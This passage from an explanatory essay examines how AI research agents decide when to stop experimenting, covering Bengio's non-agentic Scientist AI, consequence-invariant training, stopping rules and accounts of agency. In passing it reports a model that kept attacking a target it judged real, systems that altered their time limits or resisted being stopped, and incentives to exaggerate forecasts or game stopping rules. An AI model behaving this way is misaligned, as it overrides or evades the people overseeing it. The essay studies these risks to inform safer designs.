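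Any habit a model has of stopping early or late can change with its setup. In the pilot runs, Opus 4.8 worked on the same two questions without extended reasoning and submitted its papers within a few days. With extended reasoning, it worked until close to the deadline. The researchers had also changed the scaffold in between, so extended reasoning may not explain the whole difference.

The agents may also lack a usable estimate of what further work is worth. They could find flaws and list experiments to run next, but their instructions did not require them to estimate how much an experiment would improve the paper or to compare that with its cost. Kirgis and colleagues wanted them to spend the budget, so any experiment with a reasonable chance of improving the paper was worth running.

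Fei and colleagues describe a run in which this comparison was easy to make. The agent's score was its average result across six problems. It was ahead of the reference method on four but far behind on one, where it scored −12.1. The agent recognised that this problem dominated the average, made one more attempt at it, and decided that a lack of data prevented further progress. It then turned to a problem where it was already ahead and raised its result from 0.38 to 0.79, which added 0.07 to the average. Improving the worst result by about 3.5 per cent would have added as much.

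Fei and colleagues consider this a misuse of effort, but they don't check whether the agent was right about the lack of data. If it was, moving on was sensible; otherwise, it gave up on its most valuable problem after too little testing, much as the detector agent gave up on its six approaches.

The evidence therefore counts against the explanations that the agents couldn't see their budgets and that they couldn't see the flaws in their work. It doesn't show whether they stopped out of habit or because they misjudged what more work would achieve. Researchers could test this by asking an agent, each time it tries to stop, to predict the score its paper would get after another day's work, and then making it do that work. If its predictions were accurate and it still tried to stop when it expected a large gain, the cause would more likely be habit. If it kept predicting no gain while the paper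 kept improving, the cause would be poor estimation.

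## Scientist AI: where a non-agentic design would place the decision to stop

In most of the research agents described so far, one language model forecasts what an experiment will show, decides whether to run it and judges when the work is finished. Yoshua Bengio, a machine-learning researcher at the Université de Montréal, wants to separate the forecasting from the two decisions. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes Scientist AI, a system that explains observations and estimates probabilities but pursues no goals. If such a system only answers questions, something else has to decide when the experiments end.

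Bengio and colleagues propose Scientist AI as a safer alternative to AI that pursues goals, which may deceive people or resist being switched off because doing so helps with almost any goal. Their design would have one part that generates theories to explain the data and another that uses those theories to answer questions, and both would keep track of their uncertainty. The group wants Scientist AI to help human scientists, check actions that other AI systems propose, and help researchers build more capable systems safely.

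### From predictions to experiments

Bengio and colleagues argue that probabilistic predictions can be used to design experiments, so discovery doesn't need agents trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a system for the results of its actions. One way to do this could be to choose experiments by their expected information gain, which is defined in terms of such predictions.

Suppose the yield of a reaction has dropped, and chemists think a failing catalyst and an impure solvent are equally likely causes. They can repeat the reaction with fresh solvent or at a higher temperature. A predictor gives the expected yield under each theory, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points.

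| Experiment | Yield if the catalyst is failing | Yield if the solvent is impure | Expected information gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fresh solvent | 40% | 60% | 0.91 bits |
| Higher temperature | 50% | 55% | 0.16 bits |

A short program can calculate the last column from the other numbers and choose the fresh solvent. The predictor has only predicted what would happen, and it gains nothing if the laboratory runs one experiment rather than the other.

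A stopping rule can use the same numbers. If the yield with fresh solvent is 40 per cent, a failing catalyst becomes about 3,000 times as probable as an impure solvent. Less than 0.005 bits of uncertainty remain, so another experiment on this question would add almost no information.

### Rewarding accuracy but not consequences

*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out requirements for the forecasting component, called the Predictor. Software first rewrites the training data so that claims aren't mistaken for facts. *AI Safety* (Lu and Bengio, 2026) gives the example of a company that says its product is safe. The data record that the company said so on a certain date, and the Predictor has to judge whether the product really is safe. Training then brings the Predictor's answers as close as possible to the posterior probabilities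 that follow from a fixed set of such records.

The central requirement is consequence-invariant training. Nothing in the training process may reward, penalize, rank or select a version of the Predictor because of the consequences of its answers, whether actual, predicted or desired. This rule also applies when developers choose among saved versions. The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers, but training scores it only on how well the forecasts match what the data support.

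Rewarding a predictor for accuracy in the real world would not be enough to keep it from steering events, because some forecasts are self-fulfilling. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a number moves up or down by 1 at each step, and the predictor publishes a probability that it will move up. Any forecast between 25 and 75 per cent becomes the true probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. The predictor could forecast 75 per cent whenever the number was below 10 and 25 per cent whenever it was above 10. Its forecasts would be perfectly accurate and would also steer the number towards 10.

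The formal version of the requirement rules this out by symmetry. Training must treat two futures alike if nothing known beforehand distinguishes them. In the example, the future looks the same with up and down swapped, so a predictor with this symmetry that pushes the number up at 5 must push it down equally hard at −5, and can't steer towards 10 from both places. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it could still steer towards 0, which the swap leaves in place. They impose the symmetry only on the training process, because an imperfectly trained Predictor may make lopsided errors.

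A mistaken forecast that further experiments will reveal little can also go uncorrected, because the laboratory may end the campaign without running the experiments that would expose the mistake. This happened to Cheng and Huan's system during training. Consequence-invariance removes any reward for making such forecasts in order to end a campaign, but it doesn't prevent ordinary errors. A laboratory could look for these errors by continuing a random tenth of the campaigns that its stopping rule would end. It could not use the extra results to reward or penalize the current Predictor, but it could add them to the dataset for the next one.

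Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on the probability that training produces a dangerous Predictor, but the proof offers little protection against stopping too soon. It assumes that dangerous Predictors are rare among those with similar training scores and that training does not strongly favour them. Bengio and colleagues argue for both assumptions but do not prove them.

The argument for rarity concerns harms that require many coordinated errors. In their illustration, seriously harming 100 users of a mental-health chatbot takes 10,000 wrong safety judgments. If one Predictor in 100 made each error, and the errors were independent (which they stress is only a simplification), one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ would make them all. But a single forecast that is too low can end a campaign early, so the argument gives no reason to expect early stops to be rare.

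### Three places for the decision

In this design, any agency the system needs goes into the scaffold, whose code people can read. Bengio and colleagues require every choice made there to follow explicit, audited criteria. They leave full agents built on the Predictor for later work and don't discuss how a scaffold should end a series of experiments. The three arrangements below are an attempt to work out what the requirements would allow, not their proposals.

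The simplest arrangement is for a person to decide after each result, using the Predictor's probabilities. This fits the requirements as long as the person's reactions don't influence training. If developers rewarded the Predictor for answers that users liked, or kept the version whose advice had led to the most discoveries, they would be selecting it for the consequences of its answers. The arrangement is slow, and a campaign could not run overnight without someone awake to make the decisions. A person who stops when the evidence looks good enough also still needs a method such as e-values to control false positives.

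Alternatively, scaffold code can compare the predicted information gain with a stated threshold. With a threshold of 0.2 bits per experiment, the code in the solvent example would test the fresh solvent and, after a typical result, stop. This arrangement fits the requirements best because the criterion is a line of code that anyone can check, and the Predictor supplies only forecasts. The Predictor also doesn't need retraining between experiments, because the code can include each result in the next question.

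A one-step comparison still misses the value of steps such as calibration, and checking every possible sequence of experiments is rarely practical. The code could instead have the Predictor forecast how much the scaffold would learn, and at what cost, if it followed a given rule from here on. The Predictor could learn to make these forecasts from records of past campaigns, with training scored on the accuracy of the forecast and not on how well the campaign went. The code could then compare several rules and follow the best one, or stop if none was worth more than stopping, roughly in line with Cheng and Huan's theorem. The list of rules should be short, because picking the highest of many forecasts tends to select one that is too high by chance.

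This lets the scaffold take likely outcomes into account, to some extent, without training any model to achieve good campaigns. The model forecasts how a given rule will perform, but it isn't selected for making decisions that perform well.

The third arrangement trains a policy on the return from whole campaigns (the information gained minus the costs). Cheng and Huan trained their system this way, entirely in simulation. Whether this training fits a non-agentic design depends on which component is trained and whether the campaigns are real.

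| Component trained on returns | Simulated campaigns | Real campaigns |
|---|---|---|
| The Predictor itself | Breaks the requirement, because training rewards predicted consequences | Breaks the requirement, because training rewards actual consequences |
| A separate stopping policy | Leaves the Predictor's training unchanged, but puts the stopping criterion in learned weights | Does the same, and also selects the policy for its effects on the world |

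Because no real outcome reaches the system during training, simulation prevents a policy from learning through trial and error how to influence an actual laboratory or the people in it. But a Predictor rewarded for answers that lead to good simulated campaigns could still score better by overstating the value of an experiment whenever that kept a high-reward campaign going.

A separate policy avoids this but is hard to reconcile with the demand for explicit criteria. Bengio and colleagues do allow a learned component that selects calls to tools such as databases and simulations. They say it should count as successful when it improves the Predictor's training objective, not when it achieves effects in the world.

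Information gain doesn't quite meet that condition. The objective measures how far the Predictor's answers are from the right probabilities given the existing data. Even a perfect Predictor could be undecided between a failing catalyst and an impure solvent, and an experiment would help by adding data, not by correcting the Predictor. A policy rewarded purely for information is therefore still rewarded for making something happen, namely an informative result.

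When a policy is trained in simulation, people can at least test the finished version before it controls anything. If it works like Cheng and Huan's policy, they can also leave the final comparison to ordinary code. A policy that keeps learning from real campaigns offers less of this protection, because it may have changed since the last test.

### When none of the theories fits

Suppose the yield with fresh solvent is 20 per cent, rather than the 40 or 60 per cent that the two theories predict. Because 20 is much further from 60 than from 40, a program that considers only these theories calculates that the failing catalyst is about 26 billion times as probable as the impure solvent. Almost no uncertainty remains, so the expected gain from another experiment is close to zero and the stopping rule ends the campaign with a confident answer.

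But if the catalyst theory were true, a result at least that far from 40 would occur only about once in 16,000 experiments. It's more likely that both theories are wrong, and perhaps a seal is leaking. The information calculation can't reveal this, because it measures only the uncertainty about which listed theory is true.

*When Should an AI Scientist Stop?* (Shah and Kartik, 2026) describes a system with a separate check for this situation. After each experiment, the system measures how badly the best-fitting model in its library fits all the results so far. If the misfit is above a threshold, it reports that the library is inadequate and withdraws any model it had named. Shah and Kartik call this a "stop and escalate" signal.

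They tested it with a library of three models of how the body handles a drug taken by mouth. In three test cases, the drug behaved in a way none of the models could represent, and in a fourth it nearly matched one. Early on, the system named a model in all four cases. As the misfit grew, it withdrew the three wrong answers and kept the right one. The misfit scores for the three were 0.34, 0.26 and 0.33, compared with 0.13 for the fourth.

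The result depends on the threshold, which was 0.25. At 0.30 the system would have accepted one of the wrong models, and at 0.35 all three. Shah and Kartik also tried a more common warning sign, the uncertainty in the best model's predictions. It flagged none of the cases, because a wrong model can still have low uncertainty.

They also applied a version of the check to the A-Lab's 40 reported successes. It flagged all four that were inconclusive according to the later correction, along with four of the 36 confirmed ones. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because they set the threshold using confirmed successes from the same small collection, and a rule based only on how much of the powder was the target compound did equally well. The check might still have given the A-Lab a reason to keep working on a target after a doubtful success.

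Despite its name, the signal doesn't end the campaign. The system withdraws its claim and keeps running experiments until it has settled the question or used up its budget. But it picks experiments that distinguish between the models in its library, which may be of little use if all of them are wrong. In that case, it makes more sense to hand the problem to a person who can suggest another model.

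In theory, Scientist AI would not need such a check. Bengio and colleagues assume that at least one model expressible in words, mathematics or computer code is correct, and the ideal posterior gives weight to every expressible model. In practice, a component called the Explainer proposes a small set of explanations for each question, which may not include the correct one. Scaffold code could query the Predictor for the probability that none of the proposed explanations is right, also run a misfit check, and call a person if either gave a warning.

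Lu and Bengio count failure to stop or escalate among the causes of recent incidents with AI agents. In security tests that Anthropic disclosed, agents were told that they were working in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. A newer Claude model stopped when it concluded that its target was probably real. An older one reached the same conclusion but kept attacking, and nothing outside the model used that conclusion to stop it. Lu and Bengio want the surrounding software to be able to pause an action, send it to a person or switch to a safe fallback, whatever the model concludes.

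### Stopping because of risk

Danger can also be a reason to stop, regardless of how much information remains to be gained. In the 2026 design, code called the Guardrail uses the Predictor to estimate how much releasing an answer would raise the odds of a specified harm, compared with withholding it. If the increase reaches a threshold, the Guardrail withholds the answer. A laboratory could apply the same test to each proposed experiment.

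Many small risks can add up, so a limit on each experiment doesn't limit the risk of the whole campaign. Bengio and colleagues set a separate limit for the system's entire period of use. They suggest that this limit could be divided among individual decisions if the deployment has a known maximum length and someone first establishes how the risks combine.

Besides saving money, a hard cap on the number of experiments lets a laboratory set a fixed risk allowance for each one. If the risks add up and the laboratory accepts a total increase of 0.5 in the log-odds of an accident, a campaign of at most 50 experiments can allow 0.01 for each. In a campaign with no planned end, any fixed allowance would eventually add up to more than the total, so the allowance would have to keep shrinking.

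The method also assumes that doing nothing is the cautious choice, which is often true of withholding an answer but not always of ending an experiment. Switching off a cooling system halfway through a reaction could cause the accident the Guardrail is supposed to prevent. Bengio and colleagues say that such cases need separate analysis and a safe default action, which for a laboratory might mean finishing the current experiment and not starting another.

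### Can a system do good science without seeking information?

A natural objection is that science is active. Researchers run experiments, ask questions and change their plans as results come in, and a competitive AI would have to do the same. Its use of tools would probably involve something like planning. If such planning makes the AI an agent, a non-agentic design must forbid it, which would give up what makes science work and let more active systems outperform it.

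Bengio and colleagues reply that the component that acts can be separate from the one that must stay honest. The scaffold, or a person, can search databases or gather information in other ways and give the results to the Predictor as evidence. The Predictor can also learn to anticipate what a tool will return, because its training data include records of past tool use. Bengio and colleagues accept that the complete system may then be an agent even though the Predictor is not. Some people think this distinction is too sharp.

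The reply shows how a system built around a passive Predictor could still run experiments. Experiments matter for accuracy as well as speed, since observation alone often can't separate a cause from something that merely accompanies it. If yields always fall in summer, either heat or humidity could be responsible, and one week with a dehumidifier may settle the question better than years of further records. The argument for the Predictor's accuracy assumes that the data become steadily more informative about how the world works, so someone or something has to keep choosing informative experiments.

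The reply doesn't show that the design would perform as well as competing designs. Nobody has compared a system trained on whole campaigns, like Cheng and Huan's, with scaffold code that relies on forecasts from a consequence-invariant Predictor. Bengio and colleagues present requirements and arguments, not a working system, and they say that training the Predictor on feedback from its own actions would take it outside the setting they analyse. If systems trained on such feedback turn out to choose experiments much better, laboratories will have to decide how much discovery to give up for a stopping rule they can read.

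## Whether choosing when to stop makes a system more of an agent

If deciding when to stop is part of what makes a system an agent, anyone who wants a non-agentic system has to leave that decision to readable code or a person. Researchers define "agent" in several ways, and under most of their definitions, the power to end a campaign adds at most a little agency. The power to prolong a campaign raises harder problems, some of which remain even with a fixed budget.

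### Four accounts of agency

Bengio and colleagues treat agency as a matter of degree with three components. Affordances are the actions open to a system, and a fully conscious but totally paralyzed person has none. Goal-directedness is a preference for one outcome over another when nothing else separates them. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. They think a system needs all three to be dangerous in the ways they describe, so removing any one would deal with most of the risk of losing control.

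They give the example of a classifier, a program that sorts things into classes. It has no goal if training rewards it only for accurate probabilities, but it has a preference if training counts one class twice as heavily as another. By that standard, Wald's test acquires a preference as soon as a laboratory treats one mistake as worse than the other. If the laboratory allows a 1 per cent chance of wrongly adopting the changed process and a 20 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting it, the boundaries move from 19 and 1/19 to 80 and about 1/5, so the test requires much stronger evidence to adopt the process than to reject it. Either a procedure that only keeps a running product can have a slight preference, or the definition needs a condition about whose preference it is.

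Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023), in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, don't draw a line between agents and other systems. They list four characteristics that increase a system's agency, especially in combination:

- underspecification, or how far the system can reach a goal without instructions on how to reach it
- directness of impact, or how far its actions affect the world without a person in between
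- goal-directedness, or how far it acts as if someone had designed or trained it to achieve a particular measurable objective
- long-term planning, or how far its decisions depend on one another over time, or its predictions reach into the future

*The AI Agent Index* (2025), which documents agentic systems in use, traces their distinctive risks to the same four.

Chan and colleagues compare two ways of reviewing a scientific literature. With a search engine, the user types the queries and picks the papers. A more agentic system takes only the topic and finds the relevant papers itself. If it also decides when it has read enough, the user specifies even less. Self-chosen stopping therefore raises underspecification, and also directness of impact if nobody has to approve the ending, but it doesn't require planning.

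Chan and colleagues also separate agency from autonomy, which is the ability to run for a long time without an operator. Many factory robots are highly autonomous, but they affect only the product they are making, and Chan and colleagues do not count them as having agency. A long campaign is likewise poor evidence of agency, particularly when the persistence comes from a prompt, as in autoresearch.

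*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would follow a different policy if its actions had different effects. In the paper's example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares, and the cheese is usually on the right. The floor is icy, so a quarter of the time the mouse slips in the opposite direction to the one it chose. The mouse goes right, but if the cheese moves to the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it goes left. If the ice gets so bad that the mouse usually slips, it should set off to the left in order to end up on the right. A rock that happens to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because its size would not change if the pipe were wider.

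A thermostat fails this test because it would carry on as before if someone rewired the heater to cool the room. But its designers would have built it differently had they known about the rewiring, so the thermostat together with the process that created it does count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude the same about most policies trained by reinforcement learning. The policy is frozen once training ends, so it generally doesn't qualify as an agent, while the training process does.

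This definition can separate two systems that behave identically. In the box example, one program might store the threshold of 0.8, while another calculates it from the fee. As long as each box costs 0.02, both programs stop at the same box. If the fee rises to 0.08 and someone enters the new figure, the second program adapts by lowering its threshold to 0.6, and the first does not. But the second program can adapt only to changes that its formula can represent. If opening a box began to destroy earlier prizes, both programs would go on opening boxes.

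In *Intentional Systems*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1971) describes three stances that someone playing against a chess computer could take to predict its moves. From the physical stance, the player would calculate what the computer's circuits will do. From the design stance, the player would work through its program. Neither works in practice against a strong machine, so the player takes the intentional stance, assumes that the computer has certain information and wants to win, and works out its most rational move. The choice between stances is practical, and the intentional stance is useful when the other two take too much work.

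Ten years later, Dennett (1981) went further in *True Believers*, arguing that a system really does have beliefs if this strategy reliably predicts a large amount of its behaviour. His examples include something as simple as a thermostat, which turns off the boiler when it "comes to believe" that the room is warm enough. By the same reasoning, Wald's test could come to believe that the changed process works.

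But describing the test this way doesn't help us predict it, because anyone can multiply the ratio by 1.4 or 0.6 and see when it will stop. Lancaster University's *The Intentional Stance* gives Dennett's criterion as whether the stance predicts the behaviour most efficiently, and here it does not. Bennett, in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, adds that the stance should reveal a unity that a mechanical description misses. An animal looks for food in many different ways, in response to different signals, and wanting food may be all they have in common. Wald's test ends every campaign by the same comparison, so there is nothing more to unify. A research agent may finish by submitting a paper, declaring a problem unsolvable or proposing no next step, and "it considers the work done" covers all of these.

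The table applies the four accounts, in the same order, to systems from earlier sections. The fixed-budget planner is a network like Foster and colleagues', and people choose how many experiments it plans. The learned stopping policy is the one Cheng and Huan trained.

| System | Affordances, goals and intelligence | Four characteristics | Adapts if its actions have different effects? | Best predicted as a rational agent? |
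|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed-budget planner | Has an objective and plans well, but can't change the length | High on planning; people specify the length | Not after training; its training process does | Partly: for its choice of experiments, but a counter predicts the end |
| Wald's test | Can stop or continue; has almost no intelligence and at most a trace of preference | Acts directly, without planning | No, unless its designers count as part of the system | No |
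| Learned stopping policy | As the planner, but can also stop | High on planning; people leave the length open up to a cap | Not after training; its training process does | Often, because its networks are hard to trace by hand |
| Research agent | Substantial on all three | High on most; directness depends on who checks its work | Probably, if someone tells it about the change | Usually, though less reliably for when it finishes |

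The research agent's entry for adaptation needs explaining because its language model is usually as frozen as Cheng and Huan's networks. Kenton and colleagues note that people are easy to test because you can tell them that their actions now have different consequences, and the same is true of a language model. An agent can also adapt by revising its notes. *Continual Enterprise World Model Discovery in Dynamic Systems* (2026) describes an agent that experiments on business software, writes down the rules it infers, and revises them when the software changes, although nobody updates its model. To test the narrower question of whether a given research agent would change when it stops, one could tell it that processor time now costs ten times as much and see whether it finishes sooner.

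Many papers on research agents settle the question by definition. *Beyond AI as Assistants* (2026) defines an agent as a language model together with its context and tools, and an agentic system as one that looks for the policy that maximises the expected utility of a whole sequence of actions and observations. Under this definition, a system is agentic whether it or someone else decides how long the sequence is.

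### The case for yes

To decide whether to continue, a system has to compare a future in which its campaign goes on with one in which it ends. Choosing between two experiments does not require this comparison. In the box example, the earlier calculation showed that the search is worth 0.8 whenever the best prize so far is below 0.8. If the best prize is 0.5, stopping is worth 0.5 and continuing is worth 0.8, so Pandora would give up as much as 0.3, or fifteen times the fee for a box, to be allowed to continue.

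A system that computes a continuation value calculates how much its own further operation is worth. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI with almost any goal has a reason to preserve itself, because it can't pursue the goal once it is switched off. The 0.3 is a small, exact example of that reason, and it follows only from a preference for larger prizes and lower fees.

People also seem to regard ending their own deliberation as a mark of agency. Information Philosopher's *What if Libertarians Had Accepted What Dan Dennett Gave Them in 1978?* quotes Dennett's description of someone who has thought about an important decision for a while and tells himself that he has considered it enough. The person knows he could have kept thinking and may turn out to be wrong, but accepts responsibility anyway. Dennett thinks such decisions contribute to our sense of being responsible free agents. A scientist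 makes this kind of decision when she ends a series of experiments and publishes.

However, the passage is about people's sense of themselves, and simple stopping rules lack most of what makes it persuasive. Wald's test doesn't represent the possibility that it could have continued. Cheng and Huan's software does in a limited sense, since it estimates the value of continuing before it stops, but it doesn't accept responsibility for anything.

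The 0.3 is the value of opening more boxes, whoever opens them. If a second program were ready to continue the work just as well, switching off the first would lose nothing. The first program has a reason to preserve itself only when nobody else would finish the work, which is often true of a research agent but isn't part of the calculation.

A program can also calculate a value without having any way to act on it. Pandora's program can only open a box or stop. It has no action that would give up 0.3 to persuade someone to let it continue, and it doesn't search for one. The continuation value gives a system a reason to resist interference only if the system has such actions and chooses among them by their value. A research agent with a terminal, an internet connection and a person to write to has many more such actions.

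### The case for no

Choosing when to stop is not enough to make a system an agent. Wald's test ends its campaign when a ratio crosses one of two boundaries, and it has no plan or model of the future. A kettle that switches itself off when the water boils also sets its own stopping time.

A system that cannot choose when to stop can be just as much of a planner as one that can. In the earlier calibration examples, the planner with a fixed budget of ten experiments looked ahead, while the greedy system that chose when to stop did not. On the scale used by Chan and colleagues, the planner ranks higher on long-term planning, the characteristic most closely connected with time.

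In some problems, being able to choose when to stop does not change what a system does. In Cheng and Huan's measurement example, the best policy at a penalty of 0.25 is always to take exactly two measurements, so a system that chooses when to stop will act the same as one with a fixed budget of two. Calling only the first system an agent would require a reason other than its behaviour.

Continuing also has value without the freedom to stop. Suppose Pandora's best prize is 0.5 and she has to open exactly three more boxes. If someone halted the campaign now, she would lose 0.206 on average. If she were instead free to stop at any point within those three boxes, the same halt would lose her 0.213. The freedom to stop early adds only 0.007 to the loss, because almost all of the loss comes from boxes she would have opened either way.

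A system may influence when its campaign ends without having the power to end it. Kenton and colleagues analyse an agent whose decisions a person can override, and find that its best policy generally depends on how the overriding works. A stopping rule written by people raises the same problem. In Jain and Linares's spacecraft study, three failed or invalid proposals in a row ended the campaign. A planner that knew about such a rule would have a reason to run an easy experiment after the second failure, even if it expected to learn nothing. In the box example, paying 0.02 to open a worthless box would be worthwhile if it protected a search worth 0.3 more than stopping. A rule that only counts experiments doesn't have this weakness, because the choice of experiment can't change the count.

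The person or system that applies the stopping rule doesn't always control how long the experiments run. There is a strong case that choosing when to stop is neither sufficient nor necessary for agency. The case is weaker against the more modest claim that this choice makes a system more of an agent if it already plans towards a goal.

### What a fixed budget leaves in place

Further experiments can still be valuable when a fixed budget prevents a system from prolonging the campaign. The table shows this for Pandora when her best prize is 0.5, each box costs 0.02, and she can stop early but can't exceed the cap on boxes.

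| Boxes still allowed | Worth of carrying on | Loss if someone halts the campaign now | Gain if someone removes the cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.300 |
| 1 | 0.605 | 0.105 | 0.195 |
| 3 | 0.713 | 0.213 | 0.087 |
| 6 | 0.771 | 0.271 | 0.029 |
| No cap | 0.800 | 0.300 | 0 |

The last two columns always add up to 0.3. A tighter cap gives Pandora less to lose if someone halts her, but exactly that much more to gain if someone removes the cap. When she reaches the cap, she has nothing to lose by being switched off and the full 0.3 to gain from an extension.

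The cap is still useful because a system usually can't do what is needed to remove it, such as obtaining more money or changing a setting it has no access to, whereas resisting a halt may only require it to continue what it is already doing. But the cap has to be secure against tampering by the system. Researchers have reported AI systems that altered their time limits or resisted attempts to stop them.

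A system must also account for the gain from an extension before that gain can affect its decisions. Successive rejects takes the total number of samples as an input to its schedule and has no way to represent one more sample. A network trained on campaigns of exactly ten experiments has never been given an eleventh, so its training can't have taught it to seek one. With these systems, a longer campaign would benefit only the people who use the results.

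A research agent is different because its model has read about deadlines, and people do extend them. In the study by Kirgis and colleagues, the agents listed what they would do with more time, and the researchers gave them another day. Nothing suggests that the agents were trying to get an extension, since they had already declared the work complete. But a system with a fixed budget can still represent a longer campaign, and if training rewarded the results, it could learn that asking for more time increases its reward.

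### Permission to end early and permission to extend

"Self-chosen stopping" covers two permissions that people can grant separately: to finish early and to run longer than anyone planned. A hard cap allows the first but rules out the second.

In the box example, being able to end early is worth about as much (0.033) as being able to go past six boxes (0.030), but the risks differ. If a system ends early, the worst result is a poor answer and some unspent money, and anyone dissatisfied can restart the campaign. A system that can extend the campaign has no limit on how much money it may spend or how many chances it has to cause an accident. The laboratory can also no longer divide a total risk allowance among a known number of experiments.

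The reliability of the answer follows a similar pattern. With repeated significance tests, letting a system stop early at any of five looks at the data raises the false-positive rate to about 14 per cent, while letting it add looks without limit pushes the rate towards 100 per cent. With e-values, neither permission inflates the rate in this way, so a laboratory that uses them can decide whether to grant either one on cost and safety alone.

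Ending early can still cause harm when stopping is itself risky, as with a reaction that needs cooling, or when the system has a stake in the results. An agent testing its own earlier work could stop while the results still looked good. Requiring a minimum number of experiments limits this, provided the software counts them.

The accounts of agency differ on how much it matters whether a system may end a campaign early or extend it. For Kenton and colleagues, either permission adds a decision to the system, and if that decision serves the same goal as the choice of experiments, it belongs to the same agent. The three components used by Bengio and colleagues distinguish the two permissions better. Ending a campaign is an action, but it rules out any later ones, whereas extending a campaign allows more. Bengio and colleagues also list short planning horizons among the ways to make an agent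 safer. A hard cap shortens the horizon over which planning is useful, and permission to end early leaves that cap in place.

A laboratory can therefore let the system decide to stop early but require it to ask a person before it exceeds the cap. These requests need scrutiny, because a system rewarded for good campaigns has an incentive to exaggerate what another ten experiments would show. One proposed remedy is consequence-invariant training, which never rewards a forecast for its effects.

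### Would a system that wanted certainty ever stop?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in his 2014 book *Superintelligence* that a modest goal is not enough to make a capable AI stop. His example is a system whose goal is to make at least a million paperclips. Once it has made them, a careful reasoner still wouldn't put the probability of failure at exactly zero, because its senses and memory might be wrong. If nothing in the goal counts against further effort, the system should make more paperclips to reduce the remaining chance of failure. A goal of exactly a million doesn't help, because the system can always count the paperclips again.

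The same argument applies to experiments. Suppose the laboratory that wants to know whether a process works 50 or 70 per cent of the time starts from even odds, and its system's only goal is to give the right answer. At a likelihood ratio of 19, the system assigns a 95 per cent probability to the 70 per cent rate. One more trial can't change its answer, since a failure would only reduce the ratio to 11.4. But six failures in a row would bring the ratio below 1 and reverse the answer. Being able to change its answer after those six failures raises the system's chance of being correct by about 0.00009.

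A system that looks one trial ahead finds no benefit in continuing and stops. A system that looks six trials ahead finds a tiny benefit and continues if trials carry no penalty. However high the ratio climbs, some longer run of failures could reverse the answer, so a system that looks far enough ahead never stops. Cheng and Huan's system, which is rewarded for information, also runs to the cap when experiments carry no penalty.

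A penalty for each trial changes this. Suppose a correct answer scores 1 and each trial deducts 0.001. Even perfect knowledge could raise the expected score by no more than the remaining chance of error, so once that chance is below 0.001, no further trial is worth running. If the true rate is 70 per cent, reaching that point takes about 84 trials on average. Making the penalty a thousand times smaller only doubles the figure to about 168, because the chance of error shrinks exponentially as evidence accumulates. A system would therefore keep checking forever only if there were no penalty or it ignored the penalty.

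Repeating a trial does little to resolve some doubts, such as whether the instrument is faulty. A system with enough at stake might then look for other kinds of checks, such as a second instrument, an independent laboratory or an inspection of its own code. This is closer to Bostrom's worry about an imagined AI that consumes vast resources to remove doubts no person would bother with. The resources needed for each check still end the process eventually, but if success is worth enormously more than any check, the system may acquire a great deal of equipment first.

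A threshold avoids the problem when it is a stopping rule, but may not when it is the goal of a system that maximises its chance of success. Wald's test stops at a ratio of 19, although considerable doubt remains, because the test has no goal that another trial would advance. A system whose goal is to be at least 95 per cent sure may calculate that it has reached 95 per cent, but the calculation could be wrong. Checking the arithmetic can raise its chance of success, and so can checking that check, so the system may continue after reaching the threshold.

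Bostrom also considers an agent that accepts any plan that is good enough. Such an agent need not look for the plan most likely to succeed, but it has no reason to prefer a modest plan, and the first good enough plan it finds might be extreme. A threshold is therefore safest in a separate piece of code that compares a number with a limit and ends the campaign. Track-and-stop makes this easy because its stopping test keeps the error rate down no matter how the samples were chosen.

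Research agents have so far tended towards the opposite fault, stopping too soon. In most of the 800 runs that Fei and colleagues examined, the agent noted a serious flaw in its own work and submitted the report anyway. Anyone who assumed the agents were rational would have expected more checking, at least where time and money remained, so the intentional stance was a poor way to predict when they would finish. This doesn't refute Bostrom, who was reasoning about a consistent maximiser, but today's language-model agents aren't consistent maximisers, so his argument is a poor guide to how they behave.

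### Is the line between agents and predictors too sharp?

Keeping the stopping decision away from a predictor is worthwhile only if predictors and agents differ. A commenter on a post summarising the proposal by Bengio and colleagues objected that the proposal separates the two too sharply. The commenter argued that anyone could train an AI to classify chess moves by quality, and that it would become a chess-playing agent merely because someone labelled its outputs "moves" instead of "classifications".

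One program prints the likelihood ratio after each trial, and a technician ends the campaign when the ratio reaches 19. Another program does the same calculation but is connected to the equipment and ends the campaign itself. On the account by Bengio and colleagues, this connection is an affordance, so the second program has slightly more agency.

Kenton and colleagues give a more worrying example. In a common form of reinforcement learning, a critic predicts how much reward each action will bring, and an actor takes the action the critic rates highest. The critic does best when its predictions are accurate, and the actor only follows its ratings. If a diagram of the system doesn't show the actor as an agent, a reader could conclude that nothing in the system is trying to influence the outcome. Yet together the two pursue reward, and at a coarser level of description they form a single agent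 with a reason to control its surroundings. A model that predicts the value of each experiment, joined to code that runs the best one and stops when none is worth running, has much the same structure.

Another commenter concluded that a predictor becomes an agent as soon as anyone runs the experiments it suggests. A defender of the proposal replied that powerful agents are worrying because training selects their outputs to cause certain outcomes, even when people try to prevent those outcomes. Such a system has to change its answers depending on how people will respond, while an honest predictor gives the same answer whatever people plan to do with it, except when the forecast itself affects the result.

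The defender also accepted that agency comes in degrees, and suggested that it grows with how far training depends on outcomes, how long those outcomes take, and how much of the world lies between the system and its reward. The scale runs from a system trained on a score that depends directly on its answers to one trained for years on a company's share price. Cheng and Huan's policy is fairly low on it, because its rewards depended on outcomes but came from simulated campaigns of at most five experiments. The same design trained on months of real laboratory work would be much higher, even if it used the same comparison to decide when to stop.

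The first commenter agreed that agency is a spectrum and that the proposals move systems away from it, but doubted that the safeguards would hold for systems with superhuman abilities. Another reader pointed out that less agentic training might need more computing to reach the same ability, which could bring back some of the agency it was meant to avoid. Nobody in the discussion had experiments to settle either point.

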